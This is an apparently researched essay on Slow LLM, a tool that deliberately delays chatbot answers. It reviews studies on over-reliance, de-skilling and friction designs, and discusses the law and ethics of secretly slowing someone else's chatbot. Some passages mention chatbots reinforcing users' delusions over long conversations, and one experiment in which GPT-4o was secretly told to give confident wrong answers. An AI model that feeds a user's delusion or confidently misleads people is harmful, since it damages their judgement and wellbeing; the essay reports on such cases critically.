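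Shaw and Nave gave participants seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o beside each question. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, with a confident explanation either way.

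In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without a chatbot got 45.8% of the answers right. Those with one got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half of the questions, and still followed it about 80% of the time when its answer was wrong. They also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone.

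In a later experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate whether or not they used the chatbot. In another, Shaw and Nave offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They could evidently check its work when they had a reason to, but they still accepted most of its mistakes.

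Shaw and Nave classify 73.2% of the cases in which people consulted a faulty chatbot as surrender. This figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have thought of the same wrong answer themselves. Even without a chatbot, accuracy was only 45.8%. It fell to 31.5% with the faulty chatbot, and this drop is a better measure of the harm, which is still substantial.

The chatbot in these experiments was also far less reliable than a real one, giving wrong answers about half the time. People with access to it still got about 51% of the answers right on average, slightly more than people without it. Assuming they would follow a less accurate chatbot just as readily, it would need to be right only 36% of the time for them to do as well as people without one (0.36 × 71.0 + 0.64 × 31.5 ≈ 45.7). Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible.

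Surrender could lead to skill loss if people stopped practising for years, but Shaw and Nave didn't follow anyone over time. *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, an essay-writing experiment that Liu and colleagues mention, found differences in brain activity between people writing with AI and without it. But someone whose brain does less work on one essay hasn't necessarily become less able to write the next.

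### A "massive de-skilling event"

None of these studies shows that a whole population has lost a skill. The only one to find a loss followed 19 doctors, and they weren't using a chatbot. To support Lavigne's phrase, researchers would have to show that many people can no longer do something they could do before ChatGPT, and that heavy users have declined more than similar people who rarely use it. They could test part of this by letting half of a group of experienced programmers use chatbots freely for a year while the other half used none, and then testing everyone unaided. It might be hard to find programmers willing to give up chatbots for that long.

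School test scores are poor evidence of whether relying on chatbots erodes skills. If scores have fallen since 2022, chatbots, the pandemic and smartphones are all possible causes. A real effect could also be too small to notice in an average. If a third of pupils relied on chatbots enough to learn 0.1 standard deviations less, the national average would fall by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

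The evidence from schools is also limited. According to L O L G O P, a Stanford University review found that only 20 of 800 studies on AI in schools produced causal results. FutureEd quotes a researcher, Rismanchian, who fears that cognitive surrender "might be going on in writing, science, everything", but it acknowledges that the working paper behind his remark, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, doesn't settle how much students use AI for schoolwork or how much it harms them.

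Lavigne's word "massive" is easier to defend than "de-skilling". About one in four American adults use chatbots every day, and if even a minority of students use them as the Turkish ones did, a great many people are learning less than they could. But those students are failing to acquire skills rather than losing them, which may be harder to notice. A student who has never written an essay alone has no earlier ability to compare himself with, as Coldicutt's acquaintances did, and may not recognise himself in Lavigne's question.

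### What people gave up to earlier tools

People usually respond to worries like Lavigne's by saying that tools have always replaced some skills and led people to gain others. Most office workers can no longer use a slide rule or do long division quickly, and many drivers would struggle to cross an unfamiliar city with a paper map. Hardly anyone would give up calculators and satellite navigation to regain those skills. Coldicutt worries about chatbots too, but she thinks the best technologies let people do things they otherwise couldn't, as binoculars and telephones do.

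The reply is right that losing a skill isn't necessarily harmful. A person who can't do long division suffers little, because calculators are cheap, work without an internet connection and almost never make mistakes. Chatbots are less dependable. A company can change one overnight or raise its price, and users may need some expertise to notice when it is wrong. The programmers who learned Trio with AI did worst on debugging, so they were least prepared for the work that remains when AI writes the code.

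Defenders of chatbots can answer that the models keep improving, and that nobody checks a calculator. If a chatbot became as reliable as a calculator at some task, an adult who had forgotten how to do it would have lost little. This answer is much less convincing for learners, because many skills depend on earlier ones. A student who has never done algebra will struggle to understand calculus however accurate the chatbot is, and may not know enough to ask it a useful question. According to Oreopoulos and Low, Khan Academy's own leaders have acknowledged that students often struggled to formulate questions for Khanmigo.

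A shopkeeper with a calculator still has to decide which sums will show whether a discount will pay for itself, whereas a chatbot can choose the calculation, do it and recommend a price. Shaw and Nave distinguish between offloading and surrender. A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot only for the arithmetic is offloading, much as with a calculator, but one who accepts the recommended price without wondering how the chatbot reached it has surrendered the judgement as well.

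Lavigne might also object that people don't value skills only for what they produce. Someone may want to be able to write a good letter to a friend even if Claude could write a better one. Coldicutt's acquaintances complained of feeling less capable, not of doing worse work. Adults can decide which abilities are worth keeping up, but children can't yet know, and schools have had to choose for them before. After calculators became cheap, schools generally kept teaching arithmetic by hand and let pupils use calculators once they had learned it.

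## Does a slower chatbot change how people use it?

Nobody appears to have published a study of how Slow LLM affects its users. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with other delays. Their results differ, partly because only some participants were free to leave.

Only two people have described using Slow LLM. Caswell, the Tom's Guide reviewer, switched from the slowed chatbot to Google, while Lavigne told 404 Media that he went back to writing his program himself. The difference may come from their tasks, since Google could answer her question but couldn't finish his program. Neither is a typical user, because Caswell calls herself an "AI power user" and Lavigne had reason to want Slow LLM, his own project, to work.

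### Two, nine or twenty seconds

At New York University, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues ran the most direct test of a deliberately slowed chatbot, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026). They gave a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o to 240 American adults who already used AI assistants at least once a month. Each participant had one fixed delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every answer.

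About half the participants did three creative tasks, such as inventing a slogan or writing the missing middle of an article. The others did three advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who was thinking of becoming a full-time artist. They could question the chatbot as often as they liked.

The delay made no detectable difference to how many prompts people sent or how often they copied and pasted. The kind of task mattered more: people sent an average of 6.2 prompts for creative tasks and 5.1 for advice tasks. But the experiment had only about 80 people at each delay, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. A 10% drop, for example, would be about half a prompt per person, which is within the range of chance.

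People's opinions of the answers did change, although the same model wrote all of them. On a seven-point scale, people who waited 2 seconds rated the answers' thoughtfulness 5.76 on average, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness ratings also rose, from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9, but the 20-second group's ratings didn't differ clearly from either.

Afterwards, 140 people who had noticed a delay described how it affected them. About 45% said it made little or no difference, and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five reported using the time productively, for instance to reread the instructions or plan the next question, and all five had waited 9 seconds. Twelve had changed how they used the chatbot, for example by putting more into each prompt.

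These findings count against Lavigne's hope that a wait will make people think about their dependence on chatbots. Most of the participants kept using their chatbots as before, and some thought more highly of them. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, the university's account of the study, warns that people may place undue trust in slower systems even if the answers are no better. Someone who assumes that a slow answer is more carefully thought out has less reason to check it. That would be especially worrying for a user who already believes that ChatGPT understands him better than his doctors do.

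The danger is only a possibility, because participants rated their trust about the same at every delay. They were also paid to finish the tasks, so they had a reason to wait 20 seconds, and people at home might not.

### Words that arrive slowly

Slow LLM stretches out the whole answer, whereas Tan and colleagues delayed only the start. Once their chatbot began, it showed 25 tokens (fragments of text) a second, or very roughly 1,100 words a minute, which is faster than people read. A gap of 0.3 seconds between tokens, as in the earlier worked example, would produce about 150 words a minute. Most adults read faster than this, so they would keep having to wait for the next word.

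In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) showed 297 people AI writing that appeared at five different speeds. They found that speed was related to how trustworthy the tool seemed and how good people thought the text was. According to *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), the text got its best ratings when it appeared slightly faster than people normally read. The effect was small, but it suggests that people may rate text lower when it appears more slowly than they read.

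People can judge an answer more harshly when it appears instantly. Chen and colleagues studied compar:IA, a French government site where visitors put the same question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. To save money, the site sometimes showed a stored answer almost at once instead of generating a new one. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually, but only 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters were also more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect.

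However, among answers that appeared gradually, the slower ones did not get more votes. Slow LLM users may therefore be less likely to mistake slowness for thought than people who wait through a silent pause. A longer initial pause and slower text could have quite different effects, and no experiment has yet tested the two together.

### People who are free to leave

Chen and colleagues also looked at whether a longer wait made people less likely to ask another question. They studied unplanned delays, which happen when a chatbot's servers are busy. Answers of similar length from the same model therefore take longer on some days than on others. This variation let the researchers largely separate the effect of waiting from the effect of asking a harder question.

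In 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, visitors asked a second question 23.1% of the time. Each doubling of the wait reduced that share by about 1.3 percentage points, mostly among the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, the share was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest tenth, a loss of roughly one follow-up question in six.

In the worked example, an answer takes six times as long as usual, which would be an extreme slowdown by compar:IA's standards. It therefore seems reasonable to guess that Slow LLM would prevent one follow-up question in six, or somewhat more. Lavigne could fairly call that a change in behaviour, although people would still ask most of their follow-up questions.

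The researchers found a similar pattern in 4.4 million replies from WildChat, a service that gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for their conversations. Users were less likely to send another message after a slower reply. When the researchers looked only at delays caused by busy servers, the effect was clear for the older GPT-3.5 models but not for GPT-4 and related models.

Asking fewer questions isn't necessarily a benefit. Chen and colleagues point out that people may stop because they have what they need. They might also think for themselves, open another chatbot or lose interest, and the data don't show which happened. Some of the messages people didn't send could have been useful challenges, such as requests for evidence. If Slow LLM discouraged those, it would leave users with the first answer, uncorrected.

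Delay may matter more to people who treat a chatbot as a companion. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that people who talked with computer characters powered by an LLM found them less engaging and less competent when they replied slowly, and were less willing to talk to them again. These results differ from Tan and colleagues', perhaps because people expect a conversation partner to answer promptly but will give a writing assistant time to work.

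Google ran much longer experiments on its search engine, delaying some users' results by up to 0.4 seconds. *Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) reports that the longest delay reduced searches by 0.59% over six weeks. The effect grew from 0.44% in the first three weeks to 0.74% in the last three. During the five weeks after Google removed the delay, the users who had experienced it still searched 0.21% less than others.

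So a delay can change a habit for a while, even after the delay ends. But the experiment can't predict how large the effect of Slow LLM would be. An extra 25 seconds is more than 60 times Google's longest delay, and nothing in the experiment shows that the effect would keep growing in proportion, which would mean a drop of about 37%. Google also treated fewer searches as a sign of less satisfied users, while Lavigne would presumably welcome fewer questions to ChatGPT.

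### A pause before an app opens

Lavigne could find more encouragement in one sec, a phone app that people install to reduce their use of social media. When they tap an app they have chosen, such as Instagram, one sec makes them wait briefly and offers the chance to turn back. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a paper on social media sessions that people regret, cites a field experiment in which 280 one sec users were opening their chosen apps 57% less after six weeks.

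This reduction had two parts. Users turned back on 36% of their attempts to open the app, and by the end they made 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. Together, these would leave about 40% of the original openings (0.63 × 0.64), which is close to the reported result. The drop in attempts is more interesting for Slow LLM because people had apparently started to lose the habit of opening the app.

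In a further experiment with 500 people, the researchers tested the features of the app one sec separately and measured how many social media videos people watched. The option to turn back had the largest effect. The delay also helped, but a message asking people to reflect did not.

Slow LLM adds a delay but no option to turn back. The delay starts only after the user has thought of a question and sent it, and each new word of the answer is a small reward for staying. People often open Instagram without wanting anything in particular, and a pause can be enough to remind them of that, but someone who has asked ChatGPT how to fix a spreadsheet still needs the answer after 30 seconds.

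| Study | The delay | Who chose it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer | Researchers | No detectable change in prompts |
| Chen and colleagues, on compar:IA | Busy servers, with a typical wait of 111 seconds in the slowest tenth | Nobody | About one follow-up question in six lost in the slowest tenth |
| Brutlag | Up to 0.4 seconds before search results | Google | Up to 0.59% fewer searches |
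| Field experiment with one sec | A short pause before an app opened | The user | 57% fewer openings |

The benefits of one sec seem to last some months. *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (2024), by Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, followed 1,039 users for an average of 13.4 weeks and found that the pauses reduced attempts to open the chosen apps. Co-author Frederik Riedel developed one sec. People who keep such an app for three months are probably more determined than most.

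A tool can also discourage use by working badly, which is closer to Lavigne's approach. *InteractOut* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) interfered with taps and swipes instead of locking people out of their apps. In a five-week field experiment with 42 people, this reduced use more than a timed lockout did. This may be partly because people can still do urgent things on a phone that responds badly, so they have less reason to turn the interference off.

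People in these phone studies had decided which apps they wanted to use less, so a delay could remind them of their plan. Someone who doesn't know about Slow LLM would see the same delay as a fault, and would naturally reload the page or try another chatbot.

People can usually cancel an obstacle they chose for themselves, which limits its effect. *Before You Scroll Again* cites a review of self-control tools in which strong lockouts worked better than notifications but often frustrated users. Slow LLM also frustrates users, but it doesn't lock them out, so they can remove it just when the wait becomes unpleasant enough to change how they use the chatbot, as Caswell did.

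### When the chatbot disappears

If Slow LLM made a chatbot unbearably slow, its users would be in much the same position as people who had lost access to one. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked heavy users in South Korea to go without LLMs for four working days and keep a diary. Ten completed the study, most of them students in their twenties.

Some participants postponed tasks until the four days were over, or dropped them, rather than do them themselves. Others accepted lower standards, including a graduate student who stopped trying to write perfect English to her professor. Searching the web felt like hard work to people who were used to asking a chatbot. One participant said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't want to learn how.

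Yet some of the diaries support Lavigne. Participants said they understood their work better when they had to work out the reasoning themselves, and felt more strongly that the results were their own. Some asked other people for help and found them more useful than a chatbot. But these are the impressions of ten volunteers who knew they would have ChatGPT back in four days. They could put off the difficult jobs until the next week, which they couldn't have done if the obstacle were permanent.

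Italy experienced something similar in April 2023, when OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks after an order from the data protection authority. Two papers measured the effect on programmers through their activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that novices' productivity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced programmers showed no significant change.

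*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) describes a shorter disruption. Programmers who belonged to an organisation were less likely to release software, but their overall activity didn't change systematically and they soon recovered. The disruption mainly harmed those with few followers and those with older accounts. The harm to older accounts is hard to reconcile with the finding about novices, unless account age is a poor measure of experience.

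Neither paper tested the programmers' skills or what they had learned. A novice whose output drops without ChatGPT may be slowly practising a skill, or may just be stuck. The censorship paper also found that Italians increased their use of tools for bypassing the block, so even a national ban didn't make everyone work without ChatGPT.

### Making people think first

Researchers have designed other obstacles, called cognitive forcing functions, to make people reason before they accept an AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared three of them, including a simple wait.

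Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions but identified the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. One group saw its suggestion only if they clicked a button. Another had to make their own choice first. A third waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

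When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time. The three obstacles together reduced this to 48% and raised the share of correct choices from 8% to 27%. People without AI got 49% right on the same questions, so the obstacles only partly offset the effect of the AI's wrong suggestions.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three. A simple wait may therefore help as much as making people answer first, but the experiment spread 199 participants over several designs and might have been too small to detect a real difference.

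This is the most promising result for Slow LLM, but participants in the experiment saw none of the AI's answer during the 30-second wait. They had the photograph and the list of ingredients in front of them and could form their own guess first. Slow LLM normally shows the beginning of the answer almost at once. If the first sentence names the wrong ingredient, the user can spend the next half-minute reading the reasons for it. Holding back the entire answer for 30 seconds would be closer to what Buçinca and colleagues tested, although Tan and colleagues' results suggest that few people would use the time well unless they had a task that invited a guess.

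Results with cognitive forcing have since been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forms of cognitive forcing did not reduce the influence of AI advice on judgements about whether psychiatric patients might become violent. These methods were particularly ineffective with people who don't much enjoy thinking hard. If the same were true of Slow LLM, it would be least effective for the users Lavigne worries about most.

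The type of question also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for a piece of writing. Questions about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Questions about what would happen if a step changed were less effective, although participants considered them more helpful. Asking both kinds brought no further benefit and may have made matters worse. Slow LLM doesn't ask its users any questions, and these results suggest that extra friction doesn't always make people think more.

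### Protecting a skill

To learn or keep a skill, people have to attempt the task before they see the answer. *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (2026) cites research in which people remembered more when they tried to answer a question before looking up the answer. Trying often helps even when the first answer is wrong.

Slow LLM gives people time to try a task themselves, but it doesn't make them use the time that way. A student could type in an essay question, see that the reply will take five minutes and begin an outline on paper. She could just as easily pick up her phone and come back when the essay is ready.

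Chatbot companies have built features that fit this purpose better. In July 2025, OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT, which immediately responds with guiding questions and hints, while Slow LLM only delays the full answer. In the Turkish school experiment, students whose chatbot gave only hints avoided the losses that followed from using unrestricted GPT-4. But students can turn study mode off, and those who most want a finished essay have the most reason to do so.

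A chatbot could go further and refuse to continue until the student had made a serious attempt. The paper on pretesting raises this possibility and notes that a model can ask follow-up questions about an unclear answer, whereas people can type anything in response to a fixed sequence of questions and move on. Lavigne's patch couldn't do this because it has no way to judge what the user has written.

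Adding obstacles after people have come to rely on AI may not be enough to break the habit. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used GPT-5 for fraction problems did worse and gave up more readily after they lost access to it. People who no longer expect to manage alone might drop a problem when the chatbot is slow, as some of the Korean diarists did.

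Researchers could test Slow LLM by borrowing the design of *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026). Its participants completed short writing tasks using a chatbot with various obstacles added, ordinary ChatGPT or no AI. After some arithmetic to distract them, they had to recognise one of their own sentences. A study of Slow LLM would also need to let people abandon the chatbot halfway and finish by themselves, as Lavigne hopes they will. Testing them without AI some weeks later would show any effect on skill.

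### Interrupting a delusion

A person whose delusion grows over nights of conversation with a chatbot needs the conversation to stop, so that he can sleep and talk to other people. Slow LLM would only slow it down. Suppose he spends a minute reading each reply and typing the next message. Increasing the wait for each reply from 5 seconds to 30 would reduce his exchanges from about 55 an hour to 40.

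He would get through about a quarter fewer exchanges in the same time, and might get bored and go to bed. But he could also stay up later, because the exchanges that used to fill six hours would now take more than eight. For someone becoming manic, the harm from lost sleep could easily outweigh the benefit of fewer messages.

OpenAI has added reminders to ChatGPT that suggest a break during long sessions. These address the right problem, but people can dismiss them. In *Gradual Interventions*, a seven-day study of 104 people who watched short videos on platforms such as TikTok, a pop-up worked at first but soon stopped working.

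People respond better to limits they have set themselves. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* describes a randomised trial of Wellspent, an app that fills the screen with a prompt to finish once users reach their own time limit. The app reduced the time they spent on their most problematic apps, but did not significantly increase their confidence in controlling their use. This may not work for a person who believes that ChatGPT is revealing his mission. He may not have set a limit while he was well, and even if he did, he would have little reason to respect it now.

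A block fits the problem better than a delay. LLM Limit, a Chrome extension listed in ChromeBoard's *Llm Limit*, combines both, with timers, daily limits and cat videos. *SlowDNS* also offers both a 30-second delay and a hard setting that prevents a site from loading. A daily limit or the hard setting could end a session, but the user could resume on another device. The London hospital's ban on ChatGPT was more reliable because staff were there to enforce it while treating the patient's illness.

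### Questions people don't need to ask

A delay is more likely to discourage the casual questions that people ask a chatbot out of habit. Someone who asks Claude to choose between two sandwiches, or to word a two-line message to a friend, could easily do it themselves, and the help may not be worth the wait.

Slow LLM would work better if the pause came before the question. SlowDNS puts it there, though its programmer set it up for Reddit, Hacker News and Instagram rather than chatbots. A version for ChatGPT could wait ten seconds before showing the text box, and offer a button to close the page. The button would copy the feature that worked best in the app one sec. People who still had a question would get an answer at full speed.

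## Is it right, or legal, to slow someone else's chatbot in secret?

People who find Slow LLM unbearable can remove it only if they know it is installed. On *SLOW LLM*, Lavigne invites people to install it on a loved one's computer, but he does not specify whether the loved one would know. He told 404 Media that it would be interesting to see how "unwitting subjects" reacted, though he knew of no successful use at a workplace or school. No court appears to have ruled on the software, so anyone asking whether secret use is legal has to rely on statutes and cases about other programs.

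### American law

The main federal law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a program or command and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer "without authorization", according to govinfo's *Title 18*, the US government's copy of the criminal code. Nearly any computer connected to the internet is protected. Damage includes any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data or a program, so it needn't be physical.

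A slowed answer still arrives complete, so its integrity is not impaired, but it is unclear whether 25 extra seconds impair its availability. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023), a guide for members of Congress, describes fairly broad readings of "damage". One court accepted that a flood of calls and emails had damaged a company's systems by making them harder to use. Another thought a computer was damaged if it no longer responded only to its owner's commands, and a laptop with a hidden copy of Slow LLM could reasonably be described that way.

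Authorisation is just as uncertain. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database hadn't broken this law, because he was allowed into the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. The court left open whether only technical barriers such as passwords can limit access, or whether contracts and workplace policies can too.

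A woman who knows her husband's password with his permission may be entitled to use his laptop. But the offence of intentional damage depends on whether she had authority to cause the damage, and he probably never agreed to that. Someone who guesses a colleague's password is in a worse position. The Congressional Research Service explains that just reading information on the screen can be a separate offence if the person had no right to use the computer.

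The nearest precedent is a lawsuit by Apple customers over software updates that slowed their iPhones. MTLR's *Stretched Beyond the Breaking Point*, a post on a law review's blog, reports that in 2018 a federal judge let their claim of intentional damage go forward but found their claim of unauthorised access inadequate, because they had chosen to install the updates. The post argues that such lawsuits overstretch an outdated law that Congress wrote with hackers in mind.

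Apple agreed to pay between $310 million and $500 million, according to *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Appeal Allowing Historic Settlement to be Distributed*, an announcement by the customers' lawyers, Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy. The settlement left the legal question open. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Gets Claims Trimmed in Suit Over iPhone 7 Performance* (2025) reports that a judge cut claims under the same Act from a later case about slow iPhones. A person whose relative secretly installed Slow LLM would have a better argument about consent than Apple's customers, because that person installed nothing. The argument about damage would be weaker, because Slow LLM doesn't slow the computer itself.

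The maximum sentence for intentionally damaging one laptop, without serious consequences, is a year in prison. It rises to ten years if the damage affects ten or more protected computers within a year, causes losses of at least $5,000 or interferes with someone's medical care. A prankster who secretly changed the settings on an office router could affect ten computers in a morning.

Victims can sue under the Act only if they meet certain conditions, such as the $5,000 loss. Someone who paid a technician $150 an hour to find the fault would have to pay for about 34 hours of work to reach that sum, so few husbands or wives could sue under it. State laws may be easier to use. California's equivalent covers anyone who knowingly disrupts a person's computer services without permission. The customers' lawyers list it among the claims that went forward against Apple.

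### British law

Section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* fits Slow LLM more closely. It covers anyone who does something to a computer that they know is unauthorised, intending to impair the computer or "hinder access" to a program or data. Recklessness is also enough, and the hindrance can be temporary. An act is unauthorised unless the person is responsible for the computer and entitled to make the decision, or has consent from someone who is. The offence requires no minimum loss and carries a maximum sentence of ten years. Someone who secretly put Slow LLM on a colleague's own laptop would probably commit this offence.

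The definition is harder to apply to shared equipment. Two people who bought a laptop together may both be entitled to decide what goes on it. A man who manages the household router may be entitled to change its DNS setting, but not to interfere with his flatmate's laptop, where the chatbot's answers slow down. The definition doesn't make clear whether the router or the laptop is the machine that matters.

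Under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance for England and Wales, prosecutors also consider whether a prosecution would be in the public interest. They look at the harm to the victim, any effort at concealment, and whether a vulnerable victim suffered considerable fear or disturbance. They would be unlikely to charge someone for a one-day trick on an amused brother, but weeks of hidden interference with a brother who was already frightened and ill would be much more serious.

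Supplying a program is also an offence if the supplier intends it for computer misuse or believes that such use is likely. Prosecutors have to prove that belief, and suspicion isn't enough. They also consider whether the developer made the program solely for crime and whether people use it legitimately. People can lawfully use Slow LLM on their own computers, or install it on a relative's computer with permission. Lavigne also works in New York, so British prosecutors would need to show a sufficient link with the UK. A case against him therefore looks unlikely.

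### Four people who might install it

| Who installs Slow LLM | Who normally has authority | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| An adult on their own computer | The same adult | The same adult |
| A parent on a child's computer | The parent | The child |
| An employer or university on its network | The organisation | Staff or students |
| A person acting secretly on a partner's or colleague's computer | The partner or colleague, or their employer | The partner or colleague |

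An adult needs nobody's permission to install Slow LLM on the computer they use, unless the computer belongs to their employer. They may want a stricter tool that they can't abandon when they get impatient. *LllM*, short for "Less LLM", allows two prompts a day on each chatbot site by default. Users can raise the limit by one, but the change takes effect only at midnight. A badge on the screen shows how many prompts they have left, so the limit isn't secret.

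Parents have more authority, because they routinely decide what a young child may do online. If a school owns the laptop, parents should ask the school first. Secrecy is also a poor way to teach. A ten-year-old who thinks ChatGPT is broken learns nothing about doing his own homework, and a sixteen-year-old who discovers the trick may learn mainly to hide what she does online. A parent could instead tell the child that the chatbot is off until the child has written a first draft.

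Employers and universities can set rules for their networks, but a technician acting alone can't assume that authority. When British prosecutors consider charging an employee with unauthorised access, they look at the contract and office practice, because the employer must have clearly defined the limits of the employee's authority. A technician who slowed everyone's chatbot as a private experiment might have permission to manage the router but not to use it this way.

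Even with management's approval, secretly slowing chatbots in an office would make little sense. At 8 minutes a day, as in the earlier example, 100 workers would lose about 3,200 hours a year, and the employer would pay for that time. Staff would also report faults that didn't exist. An open ban on ChatGPT would at least let them plan their work around it. On a university network, a slowdown would also affect students' own phones and laptops, and some students may need a chatbot because of a disability.

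Secretly installing Slow LLM on someone else's device is the hardest use to defend. The victim loses time without an explanation or a chance to object, and someone has tampered with a device that probably holds private messages. Controlling partners also tamper with phones and computers, so a person who found the extension might not be reassured to learn that an artist made it.

### What Mozilla and Google allow

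Mozilla's *Add-on Policies* begin with a rule called "No Surprises". Users should be able to understand from the listing what an extension does, and must opt in to any unexpected feature. Lavigne describes the delay in the first sentence of his listing, so Slow LLM seems to comply. But the rule works only if the person who installs the extension is also the person who uses it. If a relative installs it secretly, the person who later waits for the answers never sees that sentence.

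Google's *Program Policies* for Chrome extensions require the user's knowledge and consent for changes to device settings. This rule probably doesn't prohibit secret use of Slow LLM, because the extension changes how two websites behave, which probably isn't a device setting. The network version does require a settings change, but people don't get it from the Chrome store. Google also prohibits harm to other companies' servers, but Slow LLM leaves those running normally. Google's *Deceptive Installation Tactics* restricts how developers promote an extension, including through misleading buttons and advertisements, but not whose computer people install it on.

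Google's rules also cover marketing and web pages outside the store. They bar developers from promoting unlawful activity, so Google could object to the "loved one" joke if it read the line as encouragement to break the law. That would be a harsh reading, since the joke doesn't mention secrecy.

Google has since announced a ban on Chrome extensions that circumvent AI services' safeguards or usage restrictions, with enforcement from 1 August (Walton, 2026, *Chrome Web Store policy updates*). Slow LLM adds a delay without removing any safeguards or restrictions, so the ban doesn't obviously apply.

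### Concern and satire

The best argument for secrecy is that some people won't listen. A woman whose brother has withdrawn from his friends and spends every evening with ChatGPT may find that he gets angry whenever she mentions it. Slow LLM would still let him use the chatbot and would do no permanent damage. Families already deceive each other in small ways, such as by swapping someone's coffee for decaf.

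But she may not know what he uses it for. He might be drafting job applications, or have dyslexia and rely on ChatGPT to check his emails to clients. A blind colleague might use a chatbot to describe photographs or forms. People don't always tell their relatives or co-workers about a disability, so a prankster can't assume that a delay will only be annoying. The victim may also spend money on a faster internet connection or a new laptop because he doesn't know that somebody is slowing the chatbot on purpose.

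Secrecy also defeats much of the purpose. A delay can remind people who chose it to do the work themselves, but people who don't know about it are likely to look for a faster chatbot. The woman would be deceiving her brother for a benefit he probably wouldn't get.

Lavigne can reasonably defend his invitation as satire, since satirists often recommend things they don't expect anyone to do. Many readers will find the joke funny. But if a woman acts on the invitation, only she enjoys the joke, because her brother hasn't read the page and just sees a slow computer.

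### A relative who is already paranoid

Secretly slowing a chatbot could be particularly harmful to someone who suspects that people are tampering with his computer. If he found Slow LLM, he would have good evidence that he was right, and he might trust his family less while they were trying to persuade him to see a doctor. Even if he never found it, he might come up with his own explanation for the delay. The man who believed that OpenAI's executives had killed Juliet could easily have taken a sudden change in her replies as part of the plot.

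This risk is plausible, but nobody appears to have studied it. Many people with chatbot-related delusions are grandiose rather than paranoid, and some might assume the servers were busy. But a family can't reliably predict how someone will react, and can avoid the risk by being open about the slowdown.

No clinician seems to have published advice on secretly slowing a relative's chatbot. The usual advice to families of people with delusions is to stay calm, listen, and acknowledge the person's fear without confirming or disputing the belief. Clinicians also encourage families to seek help early, and to call emergency services if anyone is in danger. A family could tell the doctor how much time the person spends with the chatbot and ask the person to agree to a limit, as the London patient did between his two hospital stays.

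### An experiment on people who don't know

If Lavigne tried Slow LLM on a few unsuspecting friends as a joke, the US federal research rules, known as the Common Rule, might not apply. They define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. They cover federally funded work, though many universities apply similar standards to other studies. If Lavigne planned to collect people's reactions and publish the results as research, he would need to consult his university's ethics board first.

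A research ethics board would normally require informed consent. It can waive consent if the study involves minimal risk, couldn't practicably be done without the waiver and wouldn't harm people's rights or welfare. Researchers should also tell participants afterwards where appropriate. A secret delay would be hard to justify under these conditions, because the researcher wouldn't know whether somebody needed the chatbot for urgent work or was becoming psychotic.

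The second condition would be the hardest to meet, because researchers can hide a delay from people who have agreed to take part. Shaw and Nave secretly made their chatbot give wrong answers, but their participants knew they were in an experiment. Researchers studying Slow LLM could tell volunteers that their chatbot might change over the next month without saying how. They could exclude people who relied on the chatbot because of a disability or had a history of psychosis, let everyone else withdraw at any time, and explain the delay at the end. The network version would be harder to test this way, because everyone who used the Wi-Fi, including visitors, would have to agree.
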